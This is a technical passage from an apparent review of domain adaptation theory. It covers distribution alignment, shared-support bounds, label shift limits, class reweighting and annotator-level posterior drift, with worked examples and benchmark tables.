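Their method adjusts g until the two sides match. This does not require a stable P(Y|X), since the labels might depend on the domain only through details that g discards. But the right-hand side contains target labels, which the method has to replace with its own predictions. In the four-quadrant example, suppose the model has learned to label points by their first coordinate. Its predictions for the target points will match the source perfectly, so the two sides will be equal even though every prediction is wrong.

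### Shared support instead of equal distributions

Sufficient features can be useful even if their distributions differ between source and target. If every feature value in the target also occurs in the source, we can learn what to predict for it from the source labels, and reweighting can correct for differences in how common each value is. Johansson and colleagues used this to derive a bound based on missing support instead of the full distance between the distributions.

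Let L_S(z) and L_T(z) be the probabilities that a classifier is wrong at feature value z in the source and in the target. These can differ because the posteriors given z can differ. The target error is

Σ P_T(z) · L_T(z) = Σ P_T(z) · L_S(z) + η, where η = Σ P_T(z) · [L_T(z) − L_S(z)].

The term η is the extra error on the target caused by information that g has discarded. The other sum uses only errors measured on the source. To estimate it, choose a small threshold ε. Where P_S(z) is at least ε, weight the source errors by P_T(z)/P_S(z). Where P_S(z) is below ε, leave the weight at 1 and assume the worst about any additional target probability. The result for classification error is

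target error ≤ weighted source error + missing support + η,

where the missing support is the sum of P_T(z) − P_S(z) over the values with P_S(z) below ε and P_T(z) above P_S(z).

In the two-input example, with domain 1 as the source and a g that keeps a and b apart, both inputs have enough support at ε = 0.1. The rule "1 on a, 0 on b" has a weighted source error of 0.375 · 8% + 3.5 · 4% = 17%, and the other two terms are zero. The bound is therefore 17%, which equals the actual target error, whereas the bound based on total variation was 62%. With ε = 0.3, input b counts as poorly supported and the bound rises to 57%. A small ε gives a tighter bound here, but it allows larger weights, which make estimates from a limited sample noisier.

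MMD and missing support can rank two problems in opposite orders. Johansson and colleagues constructed one pair of distributions in which the source covered the target completely and another in which it did not. Their measure of missing support was 0 for the first pair and 0.33 for the second, but the MMD was larger for the first. A method that penalises MMD would therefore penalise the first pair more, although that problem was already solvable.

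We cannot measure η without target labels, because it depends on L_T(z). In the four-quadrant example, both coordinates have a weighted source error of 0 and no missing support, so the two terms we can measure do not distinguish them. However, η is 1 for the first coordinate, which always fails, and 0 for the second, which works.

### When is a representation optimal?

Ruan, Dubois and Maddison (2022), in *Optimal Representations for Covariate Shift*, asked which features guarantee success for a learner trained on any one domain and tested on any other. They assumed that the learner has unlimited source data and may choose any rule with the lowest possible source error. If several rules tied, they judged the features by the one that did worst on the target.

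They assume that each input has one best prediction, which is the same in every domain where the input occurs. For classification error, this amounts to assuming a universal Bayes classifier, as defined by Zhu and colleagues. They also assume that every label that is ever the best prediction is the best prediction for some input in each domain. Their Theorem 1 states that features are optimal if and only if they meet two conditions:

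- One classifier on the features achieves the lowest possible error in all domains at once.
- The features have the same support in every domain.

With such features, a learner trained on one domain does as well on another as the Bayes classifier does on the raw inputs.

The proof for classification starts by assuming that one classifier on the features matches the Bayes classifier everywhere. All inputs with the same feature value must then have the same best label. A learner with unlimited source data will find this label for every feature value in the source, and because the support is shared, the target contains no other feature values. Conversely, if some feature value occurs only in the target, its label does not affect the source error, so at least one of the rules tied for the lowest source error will label it wrongly.

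Optimal features always exist under these assumptions, because g can output the best label for each input. Tasche's cut-off feature does this. The probability of a positive case above the cut-off was 72% in one domain and 85% in the other, but the best guess was the same in both. Optimal features do not need equal distributions across domains either. In the two-input example, features that keep a and b apart are optimal, although alignment methods would penalise them.

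The theorem also distinguishes two problems in the counterexamples. The raw inputs allow one perfect classifier but have disjoint supports. The shifted intervals and the first coordinate of the square have matching supports, but no single classifier on them works in both domains.

Checking that one classifier works in all domains requires labels from all of them, including the target. Ruan and colleagues prove that this requirement cannot be avoided in general. If a method chooses features using only the source, and these features beat a constant feature on some target whose inputs never occur in the source, then they do worse than the constant on many other targets. One such target consists almost entirely of a single input from outside the source. Its true label is the source's most common label, but the learned classifier predicts a different one. The assumption of a stable best label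 permits this because the source contains no label for that input. The result covers targets chosen to be difficult, so it does not imply that learned features are useless on typical ones.

Ruan and colleagues used PACS to test the role of target information. They trained features on labelled images, then trained a classifier on one style and tested it on another. To imitate the worst of the tied rules, they added target images with wrong labels to the classifier's training data. The average log-likelihood of the correct labels was −0.8 when the features had been trained on all four styles and −4.2 when the target style was left out. Uniform guessing among the seven classes would score about −1.9. This confirms that target information matters in the worst case, but ordinary classifiers are not trained on deliberately wrong labels.

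In a more standard test on the DomainBed datasets, they fine-tuned a small version of CLIP with and without a penalty on features that reveal which domain an image comes from, among images of the same class. The penalty raised accuracy by 0.8 to 2.0 points on four datasets and lowered it by 0.2 points on TerraIncognita. They chose the settings using accuracy on the test domain, which gives both versions an advantage they would not have in a real application. The penalty also pushes the feature distributions within each class to be equal across domains, so the gains do not show whether shared support alone would have been enough.

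### What labels from several domains can reveal

The counterexamples concern domain adaptation. In domain generalisation, labels from the other training domains rule out many harmful choices of g. If both intervals were labelled training domains, any rule on the shifted features would be wrong half the time on average, while the reflected features would allow a perfect rule. The prediction loss would therefore be lower with the reflection. Likewise, labels from all four quadrants would reveal the problem with using the first coordinate.

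With labels from several domains, we can test directly whether the posterior is stable by training one classifier on the features alone and another on the features and the domain, then comparing their losses on held-out data. If the domain improves the predictions, P(Y|Z, D) differs between the training domains. With logarithmic loss and ideal classifiers, the improvement equals the conditional mutual information I(Y; D|Z), which is zero exactly when the posterior in the features is stable.

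*Enhancing Node-Level Graph Domain Adaptation by Alleviating Local Dependency* (2025) reports a simpler check on two citation networks. It assigns each node a source label by majority vote among its 128 nearest neighbours in the source, then compares this with the target label. The labels agreed about 70% of the time, against 22% after the target labels were shuffled, so the two domains clearly share much of their labelling. The 30% disagreement could come from noisy labels or from a real difference in the posterior, and comparing two halves of the same domain would help to tell these apart. The check used the raw node features. For the learned features, the paper shows a two-dimensional plot in which the domains are indistinguishable, but such a plot cannot establish that the posterior is stable.

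Agreement among the training domains can also be accidental. Suppose g merges two inputs, one with a 90% probability of label 1 and one with 30%. If they are equally common in every training domain, the posterior in the features is 60% in all of them. In a new domain that contains only the second input, the posterior is 30%. A classifier that always predicts label 1 is then wrong 70% of the time instead of 40%.

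A test of sufficiency would detect this. A classifier on the raw inputs could distinguish the two and would err only 20% of the time in training, so the features have lost information. If the features pass this test, Tasche's theorem guarantees a stable posterior in every new domain that has a stable P(Y|X) and contains only inputs covered by the training data. In practice, the test may miss lost information if the classifier on the raw inputs is weak.

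More training domains make accidental agreement less likely, but each one adds constraints if the features must be invariant across all of them. *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) analyses a penalty on information about the domain that remains in the features once the label is known. The added constraints can reduce how much label information exactly invariant features can keep. In the paper's experiments with a fixed training budget, target accuracy first rose and then fell as the number of domains increased.

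No test on the training domains can show what happens for inputs that occur in none of them. Suppose all the training domains lie in the upper-left and lower-right quadrants of the square. The first coordinate then predicts every training label perfectly, gives the same label posterior in every training domain, and loses no information about the training labels. It passes both tests, but a classifier that relies on it mislabels every point in a new domain that occupies the other two quadrants. Even a few labelled training points from those quadrants would reveal the problem.

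## What happens to alignment when class proportions differ between domains?

If two domains contain different shares of each class, a classifier that uses perfectly aligned features must make mistakes in at least one of them, even if the label posterior is stable in the raw inputs.

### Stable posterior or stable proportions

Papers on alignment often run together two assumptions: that the posterior P(Y|X, D) is the same in every domain, and that the class proportions P(Y|D) are. Neither implies the other. A class's share of a domain is the average of its posterior over that domain's inputs:

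P(y|d) = Σₓ P(x|d) · P(y|x).

If the posterior is stable and the inputs shift, the class proportions usually shift too, because they are the posterior averaged over the inputs. In the two-input example, label 1 makes up 76% of domain 1 and 41% of domain 2. The proportions stay the same only if the changes cancel out, as when cartoons replace photographs but half the pictures still show cats.

Under strict label shift, P(X|Y) stays fixed instead, and Bayes' rule moves the posterior when the proportions change. In terms of odds,

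P(Y=1|x, d) / P(Y=0|x, d) = [P(x|Y=1) / P(x|Y=0)] · [P(Y=1|d) / P(Y=0|d)].

Suppose an input is twice as likely under class 1 as under class 0. If class 1 makes up half the data, the odds of class 1 are 2 and its posterior is 0.67. If class 1 makes up a tenth, the odds are 2 · 1/9 = 0.22 and the posterior is 0.18, so the best guess changes from class 1 to class 0.

Strict label shift is therefore incompatible with a stable posterior whenever both classes can produce the same input. If the classes are fully separable, the likelihood ratio is infinite or zero, so the class proportions make no difference. If they are nearly separable, the posterior changes little. For an input 1,000 times as likely under class 1, it falls only from 0.999 to 0.991. Clear photographs of cats and dogs are nearly separable, but many medical measurements are not.

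### The least error that aligned features allow

Suppose the features Z have the same distribution in two domains. Any classifier on Z then predicts label 1 equally often in both. Call that share q, and let p₁ and p₂ be the true shares of label 1. In domain d,

q − p_d = share of false positives − share of false negatives.

The error is the sum of the two shares on the right, so it is at least |q − p_d|. Adding the two domains gives

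error in domain 1 + error in domain 2 ≥ |q − p₁| + |q − p₂| ≥ |p₁ − p₂|.

If label 1 makes up 50% of one domain and 90% of the other, a classifier's error rates on the two aligned domains sum to at least 0.4, so a classifier that is always right in the first domain is right at most 60% of the time in the second. *Domain Adaptation with Asymmetrically-Relaxed Distribution Alignment* (Wu, Kaushik and colleagues, 2019) proves the case where the source error is zero. In its example, the source is half dogs and half cats and the target is a quarter dogs, so target accuracy cannot exceed 75%.

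The argument holds whatever the posterior is and however g computes the features, so using a separate g for each domain would not help. With more than two classes, the total variation distance between the two label distributions replaces |p₁ − p₂|. If the alignment is imperfect, the limit falls by at most the total variation distance between the two feature distributions.

For blood cells from one patient with 10% lymphocytes and another with 40%, perfectly aligned features would lead to an average error of at least 15%, whereas pooled training gave about 2.3%.

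This limit is consistent with the earlier proof that aligning the inputs is enough when the posterior is stable. That proof applies to domains whose input marginals are actually equal, so their class proportions are equal too. A learned g changes the representation of each example but not its label or frequency, so it does not equalise the class proportions.

### The Jensen–Shannon bound

The better-known version of this limit is Theorem 4.3 of Zhao and colleagues. It uses the Jensen–Shannon distance d_JS, the square root of the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap. If d_JS is at least as large for the labels as for the features, then

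ε_S + ε_T ≥ ½ [d_JS(P_S(Y), P_T(Y)) − d_JS(P_S(Z), P_T(Z))]².

The proof starts from the fact that passing features through a classifier cannot make two distributions easier to tell apart, so the distributions of predicted labels in the source and target are at least as close as the distributions of features. By the triangle inequality, the distance between the true label distributions in the two domains is at most the distance between true and predicted labels in the source, plus the distance between predicted labels in the source and target, plus the distance between predicted and true labels in the target. Within each domain, the distance between true and predicted labels is at most the square root of the classifier's error there.

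With perfect alignment, the bound is half the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the label distributions. The table compares it with the elementary limit.

| Share of label 1 in the two domains | Elementary limit | Jensen–Shannon bound |
|---|---|---|
| 50% and 60% | 0.10 | 0.004 |
| 50% and 90% | 0.40 | 0.07 |
| 0% and 100% | 1.00 | 0.50 |

The Jensen–Shannon bound is looser mainly because, when class proportions differ only slightly, the divergence shrinks roughly with the square of the difference, while the unavoidable error shrinks linearly. The last step of the proof also replaces (√ε_S + √ε_T)² with 2(ε_S + ε_T), which loses a factor of two when one of the errors is zero. Since the divergence never exceeds the total variation distance, the bound for perfectly aligned features is at most half the elementary limit.

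Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their lower bound is not the tightest possible. In their interval example, g shifts the target so that its labels are the reverse of the source's. The two domains have the same class proportions, so both their bound and the elementary limit are zero, but the source and target errors sum to 1.

The theorem does not support the paper's further conclusion that reducing the source error and the distance between the features "will only increase the target error" when the label distributions differ. The theorem gives only a lower bound on the target error. Better alignment raises that bound, but a network whose error is well above it may still improve.

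### Matching the marginal and the posterior together

The alignment argument requires features for which P(Z|D) and P(Y|Z, D) are each the same in every domain. According to Nguyen and colleagues, such features exist if and only if the class proportions P(Y|D) are also the same in every domain.

If P(Z|D) and P(Y|Z, D) are the same in every domain, so is their product P(Y, Z|D), and summing over Z gives the same P(Y|D). The proof of the converse assumes that P(Y|D) is the same in every domain and maps every input to one point. All domains then have the same feature distribution, and the posterior at that point equals the class proportions, which are the same in every domain by assumption.

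These features are useless for classification, as Nguyen and colleagues note. Equal proportions therefore guarantee that aligned features exist, but not that any of them are useful. Suppose one domain consists of clear photographs, half cats and half dogs, and another of photographs so blurred that each is a cat with probability 0.5. The proportions are equal, and the posterior given the image can be stable. Features of the blurred images carry no information about the label, so if the features match across domains in both marginal and posterior, they carry no information about the labels of the clear images either.

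Luo and Ren (2024), in *When Invariant Representation Learning Meets Label Shift*, prove a related conflict with another goal, making the features of each class match across domains. The overall feature distribution is a mixture of the class distributions:

P(z|d) = Σ_y P(y|d) · P(z|y).

If class proportions differ between domains but each class keeps the same feature distribution, the marginal feature distribution changes unless the effects of the different proportions cancel out. With two classes, this happens only if both have the same feature distribution, in which case the features carry no information about the label. Otherwise, marginal alignment and class-conditional alignment are incompatible under label shift.

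### Experiments on digits

In 2019, Zhao and colleagues looked for this effect by training DANN to transfer between three sets of digit images, MNIST, USPS and SVHN, which contain the ten digits in different proportions. In all four runs, target accuracy rose quickly within the first ten iterations and then gradually fell, while source accuracy kept improving. We would expect this if closer alignment forced more target digits into the wrong classes. But the datasets also differ in appearance, and a harmful match like the one in the interval example could produce the same curve.

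In *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations*, Johansson and colleagues came closer to isolating class proportions. They used MNIST as both source and target, but removed digit classes from the target one by one. The source still covered every target image, and a digit's label did not depend on its domain, so ordinary training on the source should have worked well. DANN got steadily worse as more digits were removed. With MNIST-M as the target, DANN helped when few digits were missing, but as more were removed, it eventually did no better than training on the source alone.

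They then kept DANN's features and refitted only the classifier, using target labels. Accuracy recovered almost to the level of a model trained fully on target labels. So the features still distinguished the target digits from one another, but some of those digits were mapped to regions where the source-trained classifier predicted a different digit.

The results of Wu and colleagues match the theory most closely. They generated two classes of points, equally common in the source but split 10% to 90% in the target. Training on the source alone gave 89.4% accuracy on the target. DANN gave 59.1%, just under the 60% maximum for a perfectly aligned classifier with no source error. When the target classes were balanced, DANN exceeded 99%.

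They also tested digits, using a target with only five of the ten classes. The relaxed method in the table is one version of their remedy, described below. The figures are target accuracy in per cent.

| Source and target | Target digits | Source only | DANN | Relaxed alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST to USPS | 0–4 | 74.3 | 50.0 | 81.0 |
| MNIST to USPS | 5–9 | 59.5 | 28.2 | 60.8 |
| MNIST to USPS | all | 66.7 | 78.5 | 82.0 |
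| USPS to MNIST | 0–4 | 69.4 | 57.6 | 83.5 |
| USPS to MNIST | 5–9 | 30.3 | 37.1 | 41.1 |
| USPS to MNIST | all | 49.4 | 81.9 | 75.6 |

With all digits present, DANN improved on source-only training in both directions. With half of the digits missing, it did worse than source-only training in three of four cases. The exception is the fifth row, where source-only training was so poor that DANN helped despite the missing classes.

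### Evidence from larger benchmarks

*RLSbench* (Garg, Erickson et al., 2023) tested 13 domain adaptation methods on 560 source-target pairs built from 14 datasets of images, text and tables. It varied the class proportions in the target but not in the source. The popular methods often beat source-only training when the proportions were unchanged, but tended to fall below it under severe changes. This happened both to methods that align features and to self-training, in which a model learns from its own predictions on the target, so a fall in accuracy under label shift is not by itself evidence that alignment is the cause.

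For domain generalisation, the most relevant figures come from image datasets in which some classes are rare and the rare classes differ between domains. *Robust Domain Generalization under Divergent Marginal and Conditional Distributions* (2026) compares its own method with results from a 2022 study on these datasets. The table shows average accuracy in per cent for some of the older methods. CRT learns the features first, without any alignment, and then retrains the classifier on class-balanced samples.

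| Method | VLCS | PACS | OfficeHome | TerraIncognita | DomainNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled training | 76.3 | 97.1 | 80.7 | 75.3 | 58.6 |
| CORAL | 75.9 | 96.6 | 81.9 | 76.4 | 59.4 |
| MMD | 76.3 | 96.9 | 78.4 | 73.3 | 56.7 |
| DANN | 77.5 | 96.5 | 79.2 | 68.7 | 55.8 |
| CRT | 76.3 | 96.3 | 81.2 | 81.6 | 60.4 |

DANN did worse than pooled training on four of the five datasets, including by 6.6 points on TerraIncognita. CORAL did slightly better than pooled training on three. This is consistent with CORAL matching only covariances, which leaves the features more freedom to reflect different class proportions. On TerraIncognita, CRT gained 6.3 points over pooled training, far more than any alignment method.

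The 2026 paper describes these as results on held-out domains. But pooled training scores 97.1% on PACS here, compared with 85.5% in DomainBed with one style held out, which suggests that the older runs included the test styles in training. If so, the figures show how well alignment works when class proportions differ among the training domains, and are little evidence of how well it works on new ones.

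### Reweighting the classes

One remedy is to correct the proportions before aligning. Tachet des Combes, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift*, give each source example of class y the weight

w_y = P_T(y) / P_S(y),

and align the weighted source with the target. The weighted source has the target's class proportions, so the elementary limit no longer applies.

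The target has no labels, so the method must estimate P_T(y). It assumes *generalised label shift*, which means that the features of each class have the same distribution in both domains, P(Z|Y, D) = P(Z|Y). A classifier on those features then makes the same kinds of mistakes in both domains. Its error rates on the source, together with how often it predicts each class on the target, determine the true target proportions:

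P_T(predict i) = Σ_j P_S(predict i, label j) · w_j.

The class weights can be found by solving a set of linear equations with one unknown per class. Suppose a classifier correctly identifies 80% of class 1 in the source and wrongly assigns 10% of class 0 to class 1. If it predicts class 1 for 73% of the target, the true share p of class 1 there satisfies 0.8p + 0.1(1 − p) = 0.73, so p = 0.9. If the source is balanced, the weights are 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 for class 1 and 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 for class 0.

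The estimate depends on the label shift assumption. If class 1 looks different in the target and the classifier detects only 60% of it there, the classifier will predict class 1 for 55% of the target, and the same equation will give p = 0.64 instead of 0.9. *Robust Multi-Source Domain Adaptation under Label Shift* (2025) calls estimating target proportions without target labels inherently difficult. Its method allows a fraction of the source domains to violate the label shift assumption arbitrarily.

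Training the features while estimating the weights can also leave wrong weights uncorrected. Tachet des Combes and colleagues update the weights after each pass through the data, and they prove that if the source error is zero and the weighted source features match the target's, the equations return the weights already in use. For example, a perfectly aligned DANN with a balanced source predicts each class half the time on any target, so the equations would give equal class proportions even if 90% of the target belonged to one class. In the experiments, the estimated weights moved towards the true ones during training but did not quite reach them.

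In the method's original evaluation, reweighted DANN still beat standard DANN on all 100 tasks made from random subsets of the MNIST and USPS digits. The average gain was 6.55 points, and gains were larger when the label distributions were further apart. Another test used only 30% of the source images from half of the digit classes. The harm there came mostly from the alignment loss, since supplying the true weights for that loss alone raised DANN's accuracy from 83.2% to 94.4%, whereas reweighting only the classification loss raised it to 84.5%.

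That test also shows why the lower bounds do not settle whether to align. If the digits were equally common to begin with, thinning out half of them creates a total variation distance of about 0.27, so perfect alignment with no source error would cap target accuracy at 73%. DANN's 83.2% was above this cap and also above the 75.7% of a model without adaptation. Its alignment was evidently incomplete, and incomplete alignment did more good than harm. (These scores use the best epoch according to target labels, which conceals any later decline.)

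In the broader comparison, however, Garg and colleagues found that a reweighted method from the same paper often failed to beat source-only training. They got better results from a simpler procedure, which samples the source at each pass so that all classes are equally common and does the same for the target using the model's predicted labels. After training, it multiplies the classifier's probabilities by the estimated target proportions and rescales them to sum to 1. The procedure improved existing methods by 2 to 10 points under large shifts and made little difference when proportions were equal.

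Balancing the target by predicted labels is fragile because wrong predictions produce the wrong balance. *Contrastive Conditional Alignment based on Label Shift Calibration for Imbalanced Domain Adaptation* (2024) reports that doing this on OfficeHome lowered per-class accuracy by about one point, and it kept class balancing only for the source.

### Relaxed alignment

Wu and colleagues avoid estimating the proportions. They stop requiring the feature distributions to be equal and ask only that no feature value be much more common in the target than in the source:

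P_T(z) / P_S(z) ≤ 1 + β for every z.

Alignment can be relaxed by allowing the ratio of target to source feature density to reach 1 + β. Setting β = 0 gives ordinary alignment. A larger β lets the target concentrate on some of the source's feature values, so the classifier can predict a class more often in the target than in the source. If class 1 makes up 50% of the source and 90% of the target, the ratio must be allowed to reach 0.9/0.5 = 1.8, which requires β of at least 0.8. As with the shared-support bound in the previous section, the source may contain feature values that never occur in the target.

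One version of the method aligns the target only with the source examples that look most like it. Each training step keeps a fraction 1/(1 + β) of the source examples in the batch, so half of them can go unmatched when β = 1.

A larger β weakens the guarantee. If the labels given the features agree across domains, the target error is at most (1 + β) times the source error. A source error of 2% then allows a target error of 3.6% when β = 0.8, and 10% when β = 4. We have to choose β without knowing the target proportions, and if it is too small, the original problem returns. On the generated points, all five versions of the method reached at least 99.5% accuracy with β = 4. With β = 0.5, three fell below 80%. The other two exceeded 97%, presumably because training enforced the condition only loosely.

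Relaxing the condition does not ensure that the labels agree, and it gives g more ways to match the wrong classes. To rule this out, Wu and colleagues assume that the target inputs form connected clusters, each with a single label, and that every cluster overlaps with the source. In their example, the source contains small and medium-sized cats and dogs, and the target contains medium-sized and large ones. A continuous g that keeps the source classes well apart cannot split a cluster, so it must place the large cats with the medium-sized cats. The assumption does not cover domains with no inputs in common, such as photographs and sketches, where people most want to use alignment.

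### Balancing the training domains

Domain generalisation has an advantage here, because every training domain has labels. Nobody has to estimate class proportions. We can choose common proportions π(y) and weight each example of class y in domain d by

π(y) / P(y|d).

Weighting the classes equally within each training domain gives all the domains the same class proportions, so the elementary limit no longer forces errors on a classifier with aligned features. If the domains differed only in their class proportions, the weighted domains are identical and need no further alignment. An input that is twice as likely under class 1 as under the other class then has a posterior of 0.67 for class 1 in every domain.

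However, if the posterior was stable across domains before the weighting, balancing the classes makes it differ between them. In the two-input example, weighting both domains to have equal class proportions changes the posterior of label 1 as follows.

| Input | Original posterior, both domains | Domain 1 after balancing | Domain 2 after balancing |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.93 |
| b | 0.20 | 0.07 | 0.26 |

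The weights should therefore depend on the input if the posterior is stable, and on the label under strict label shift. Weighting by label when the posterior is stable makes the posteriors differ between domains. Input a also still makes up 64% of balanced domain 1 and 35% of balanced domain 2, so g could align them only by merging a and b, and the merged feature would have a posterior of 0.5 in both. With labels from several domains, we can at least compare P(Y|X, D) and P(X|Y, D) across them before choosing which weights to use.

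Balancing also reduces the effective sample size when a class is rare. If a class makes up 1% of a domain with 1,000 examples, giving it half the total weight makes its 10 examples count as much as the other 990. By the earlier formula, the effective sample size is then about 40. If a class is missing from a domain altogether, no weights can balance that domain, and full alignment would still cause errors.

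### The unseen domain's proportions

Balancing the training domains does not change the class proportions in the deployment domain. If g aligned that domain perfectly with the training data, the classifier would predict each class as often as it did in training. Suppose pneumonia rises from 0.1% of patients to 5%, as in the chest X-ray example. A classifier that flagged 0.1% of patients in training would still flag only 0.1%, and so miss at least 98% of the cases.

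A model can be robust to unknown proportions if the features of each class stay the same in the new domain. Its error there is

error = Σ_y P(y|new) · e_y,

where e_y is the error on class y, measured in training. Suppose one classifier errs on 5% of class 0 and 20% of class 1, and another errs on 12% of each. The first has an error of 6.5% in a domain where class 1 makes up a tenth of the data, and 18.5% where it makes up nine tenths. The second has an error of 12% in both. Without knowing the proportions, we can minimise the largest e_y, which caps the error in any such domain. Tachet des Combes and colleagues use the same quantity in their theory, where the source and target errors together are at most twice the largest class error.

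*Robust Domain Generalization under Divergent Marginal and Conditional Distributions* derives a bound for when the features of each class change as well:

error in new domain ≤ training error + Σ_y |P(y|new) − P(y|train)| · e_y + change in the features of each class.

The middle term is the most that unknown class proportions can add to the error. For the first classifier above, trained on balanced data and used where class 1 makes up nine tenths of the examples, it is 0.4 · 5% + 0.4 · 20% = 10 points. The error actually rises by only 6 points, from 12.5% to 18.5%, because having fewer examples of class 0 also removes some errors. Lowering the error on every class shrinks this term, but nobody can calculate it in advance for a domain without data.

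Unlabelled inputs from the new domain would help to estimate its class proportions. *Should Bias be Eliminated?* (2025) describes online methods that update these estimates during use, without target labels. A classifier trained on balanced data could then correct its probabilities, for example lowering the probability of class 1 from 0.67 to 0.18 if that class made up only a tenth of the new cases. Using target inputs is no longer domain generalisation in the strict sense, and the usual estimators still need the distribution of features within each class to stay the same. Tachet des Combes and colleagues left extending their method to domain generalisation as future work, since its equations need predictions on the target.

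## What happens to alignment when the same input has different labels in different domains?

Alignment cannot detect or correct a change in the posterior. Suppose only one input can occur, and it has label 1 with probability 0.9 in domain 1 and 0.1 in domain 2. The input marginals are identical, so every alignment penalty is zero before training. If the domains are equally common, each label makes up half of the merged data, and any rule that uses only the input errs 50% of the time. A rule that also uses the domain can reduce this to 10% by predicting 1 in domain 1 and 0 in domain 2.

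The three-term bound of Zhao and colleagues shows where the error comes from. For the rule "always 1", with domain 1 as the source, the source error is 10%, the distance between the marginals is 0, and the labelling functions differ by 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. These terms sum to 90%, which is exactly the rule's error in domain 2. Alignment can reduce only the distance between the marginals, which is already 0.

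Balancing the classes would not help in general. Suppose we add a second, equally common input with the probabilities reversed, so that it has label 1 with probability 0.1 in domain 1 and 0.9 in domain 2. The two labels are now equally common in each domain, but the best single rule still errs 50% of the time.

### What information about the domain is worth

Zhu and colleagues compare the lowest errors achievable by the three kinds of rule in their definition of a universal Bayes classifier: R_pool with the input alone, R_DI with partial information m about the domain (the metadata), and R_full with the exact domain. They prove that

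R_pool ≥ R_DI ≥ R_full.

The first inequality holds because a rule can always ignore the metadata. The second holds under the assumption that the metadata add nothing once the exact domain is known.

In the one-input example, suppose the metadata give the correct domain 80% of the time. When they indicate domain 1, label 1 has probability 0.8 · 0.9 + 0.2 · 0.1 = 0.74. The best rule predicts the more likely label for the indicated domain and is wrong 26% of the time, compared with 50% without domain information and 10% when the domain is known.

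Their Theorem 1 bounds the gain from metadata. It uses the margin γ(x, m), which is the probability of the most likely label minus that of the second most likely, given the input and the metadata:

E[γ(x, m) · 1{the two best rules differ}] ≤ R_pool − R_DI ≤ P(the two best rules differ).

The indicator 1{…} is 1 when the best rules with and without metadata make different predictions, and 0 otherwise. In the example, the margin is 0.74 − 0.26 = 0.48 and the rules differ half the time, so the gain lies between 24 and 50 percentage points. The actual gain is 50 − 26 = 24 points. With two labels the lower bound is always exact, because wherever the rules differ, the rule without metadata picks the less likely label, which raises its error rate there by the full margin.

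Theorem 3 gives the same kind of bound for using the exact domain instead of metadata. The margin given the exact domain is 0.8, and the best prediction from metadata differs from the best prediction given the exact domain 20% of the time. Knowing the exact domain therefore reduces the error by 0.8 · 0.2 = 0.16, or 16 points, which matches the drop from 26% to 10%.

Theorem 2 guarantees a minimum gain under two conditions. The margin must be at least γ for every input and every value of the metadata. Also, if we draw two values of the metadata independently for the same random input, the best predictions must differ with probability at least ε. Then

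R_pool − R_DI ≥ γε/2.

If the metadata identify the domain exactly, γ = 0.8 and ε = 0.5 in the example, so the guaranteed gain is 20 points, while the actual gain is 40. With the metadata that are right 80% of the time, the guaranteed gain is 12 points and the actual gain is 24. The bound is tighter when most domains agree. If domain 1 supplied 90% of the data, ε would be 2 · 0.9 · 0.1 = 0.18, and the guaranteed gain would be 7.2 points, compared with an actual gain of 8.

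A single input whose two most likely labels are equally probable is enough to make the margin γ zero. Theorem 2 then guarantees nothing, although Theorem 1 still applies. All three theorems compare the best possible rules, so they do not establish how many training domains a learner needs before it can use the metadata well.

*Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) notes that a problem is learnable only if something relevant stays the same between training and deployment. Here, the relation between the label and the pair (x, m), averaged over the population of domains, stays the same. Adding the metadata m to the input x therefore restores a version of the stable-posterior assumption.

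### Sentences that people read differently

Zhu and colleagues tested the theory on a sentiment dataset in which each annotator is a domain. Four or five annotators rated each sentence from 1 (very negative) to 5 (very positive). For one sentence about the appearance of old people, two annotators chose "very positive", two chose "somewhat positive" and one chose "very negative". A rule that uses only the sentence can match at most two of those five labels.

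The training set has 59,235 labels from 1,481 annotators, and the test set has 1,419 labels from 878 annotators. The metadata cover twelve attributes of each annotator, including age, income, education and politics. Zhu and colleagues put this profile and the sentence into one prompt and fine-tuned BERT, an early language model, to predict that annotator's label.

| Method | Information used for a prediction | Test accuracy (%) |
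|---|---|---|
| Pooled training | sentence | 49.1 |
| CORAL | sentence | 48.4 |
| D3G | sentence and profile | 54.2 |
| Pooled training with profile | sentence and profile | 90.5 |

D3G trains a separate output layer for each training domain and uses the metadata to weight their predictions. Training these layers is difficult here because the average annotator supplied only about 41 labels.

CORAL did slightly worse than ordinary pooled training. If annotators received sentences roughly at random, their input marginals already matched, as in the one-input example, and CORAL had nothing useful to align.

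Zhu and colleagues report about 40% disagreement between annotators and treat it as a sign of large posterior drift, but disagreement alone does not establish drift. If all annotators drew labels at random from the same posterior, they would still often disagree, and knowing the annotator would not improve predictions. Better evidence of drift is that knowing the annotator does improve predictions.

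### Known annotators and new ones

The 90.5% does not measure performance in unseen domains, because the test annotators also appear to be in the training set. Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) count 60,654 labels from 1,481 annotators in the whole dataset in *Beyond Demographics*. Zhu and colleagues' training and test sets total exactly 60,654 labels, and the training set alone has 1,481 annotators. Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2023) used training and test sets that match these in size in *You Are What You Annotate*, and state that both contain the same annotators. The test sentences probably do not appear in the training set, since Zhu and colleagues describe the training sentences as tweets and the test sentences as coming from blog posts.

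When the same annotators appear in the training and test data, a detailed profile can identify an individual annotator. Orlikowski and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning Llama 3 8B, a larger language model, on five tasks that included the sentiment data. They gave it the text alone, the text with four attributes of the annotator (age, gender, race and education), or the text with an identification number. For known annotators, the attributes improved predictions, most of all for annotators whose combination of attributes was unique. The identification number improved predictions much more, and using both was not substantially better than using the number alone. For new annotators, neither the attributes nor the number gave more than a negligible gain.

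Deng and colleagues had found the same contrast in 2023. Their model learns a vector for each annotator and another that summarises the labels the annotator gave to other texts. The table shows BERT's accuracy in per cent. The results with these vectors are for the best of three ways to use them, which slightly overstates their benefit.

| Task | Known annotators, text only | Known annotators, with vectors | New annotators, text only | New annotators, with vectors |
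|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 47.1 | 64.6 | 43.9 | 40.8 |
| Emotions | 63.0 | 70.0 | 62.9 | 62.0 |
| Humour | 54.3 | 58.2 | 54.3 | 53.5 |
| Inference from a text | 40.8 | 44.4 | 40.8 | 40.8 |
| Hate speech | 75.1 | 76.7 | 74.9 | 74.2 |

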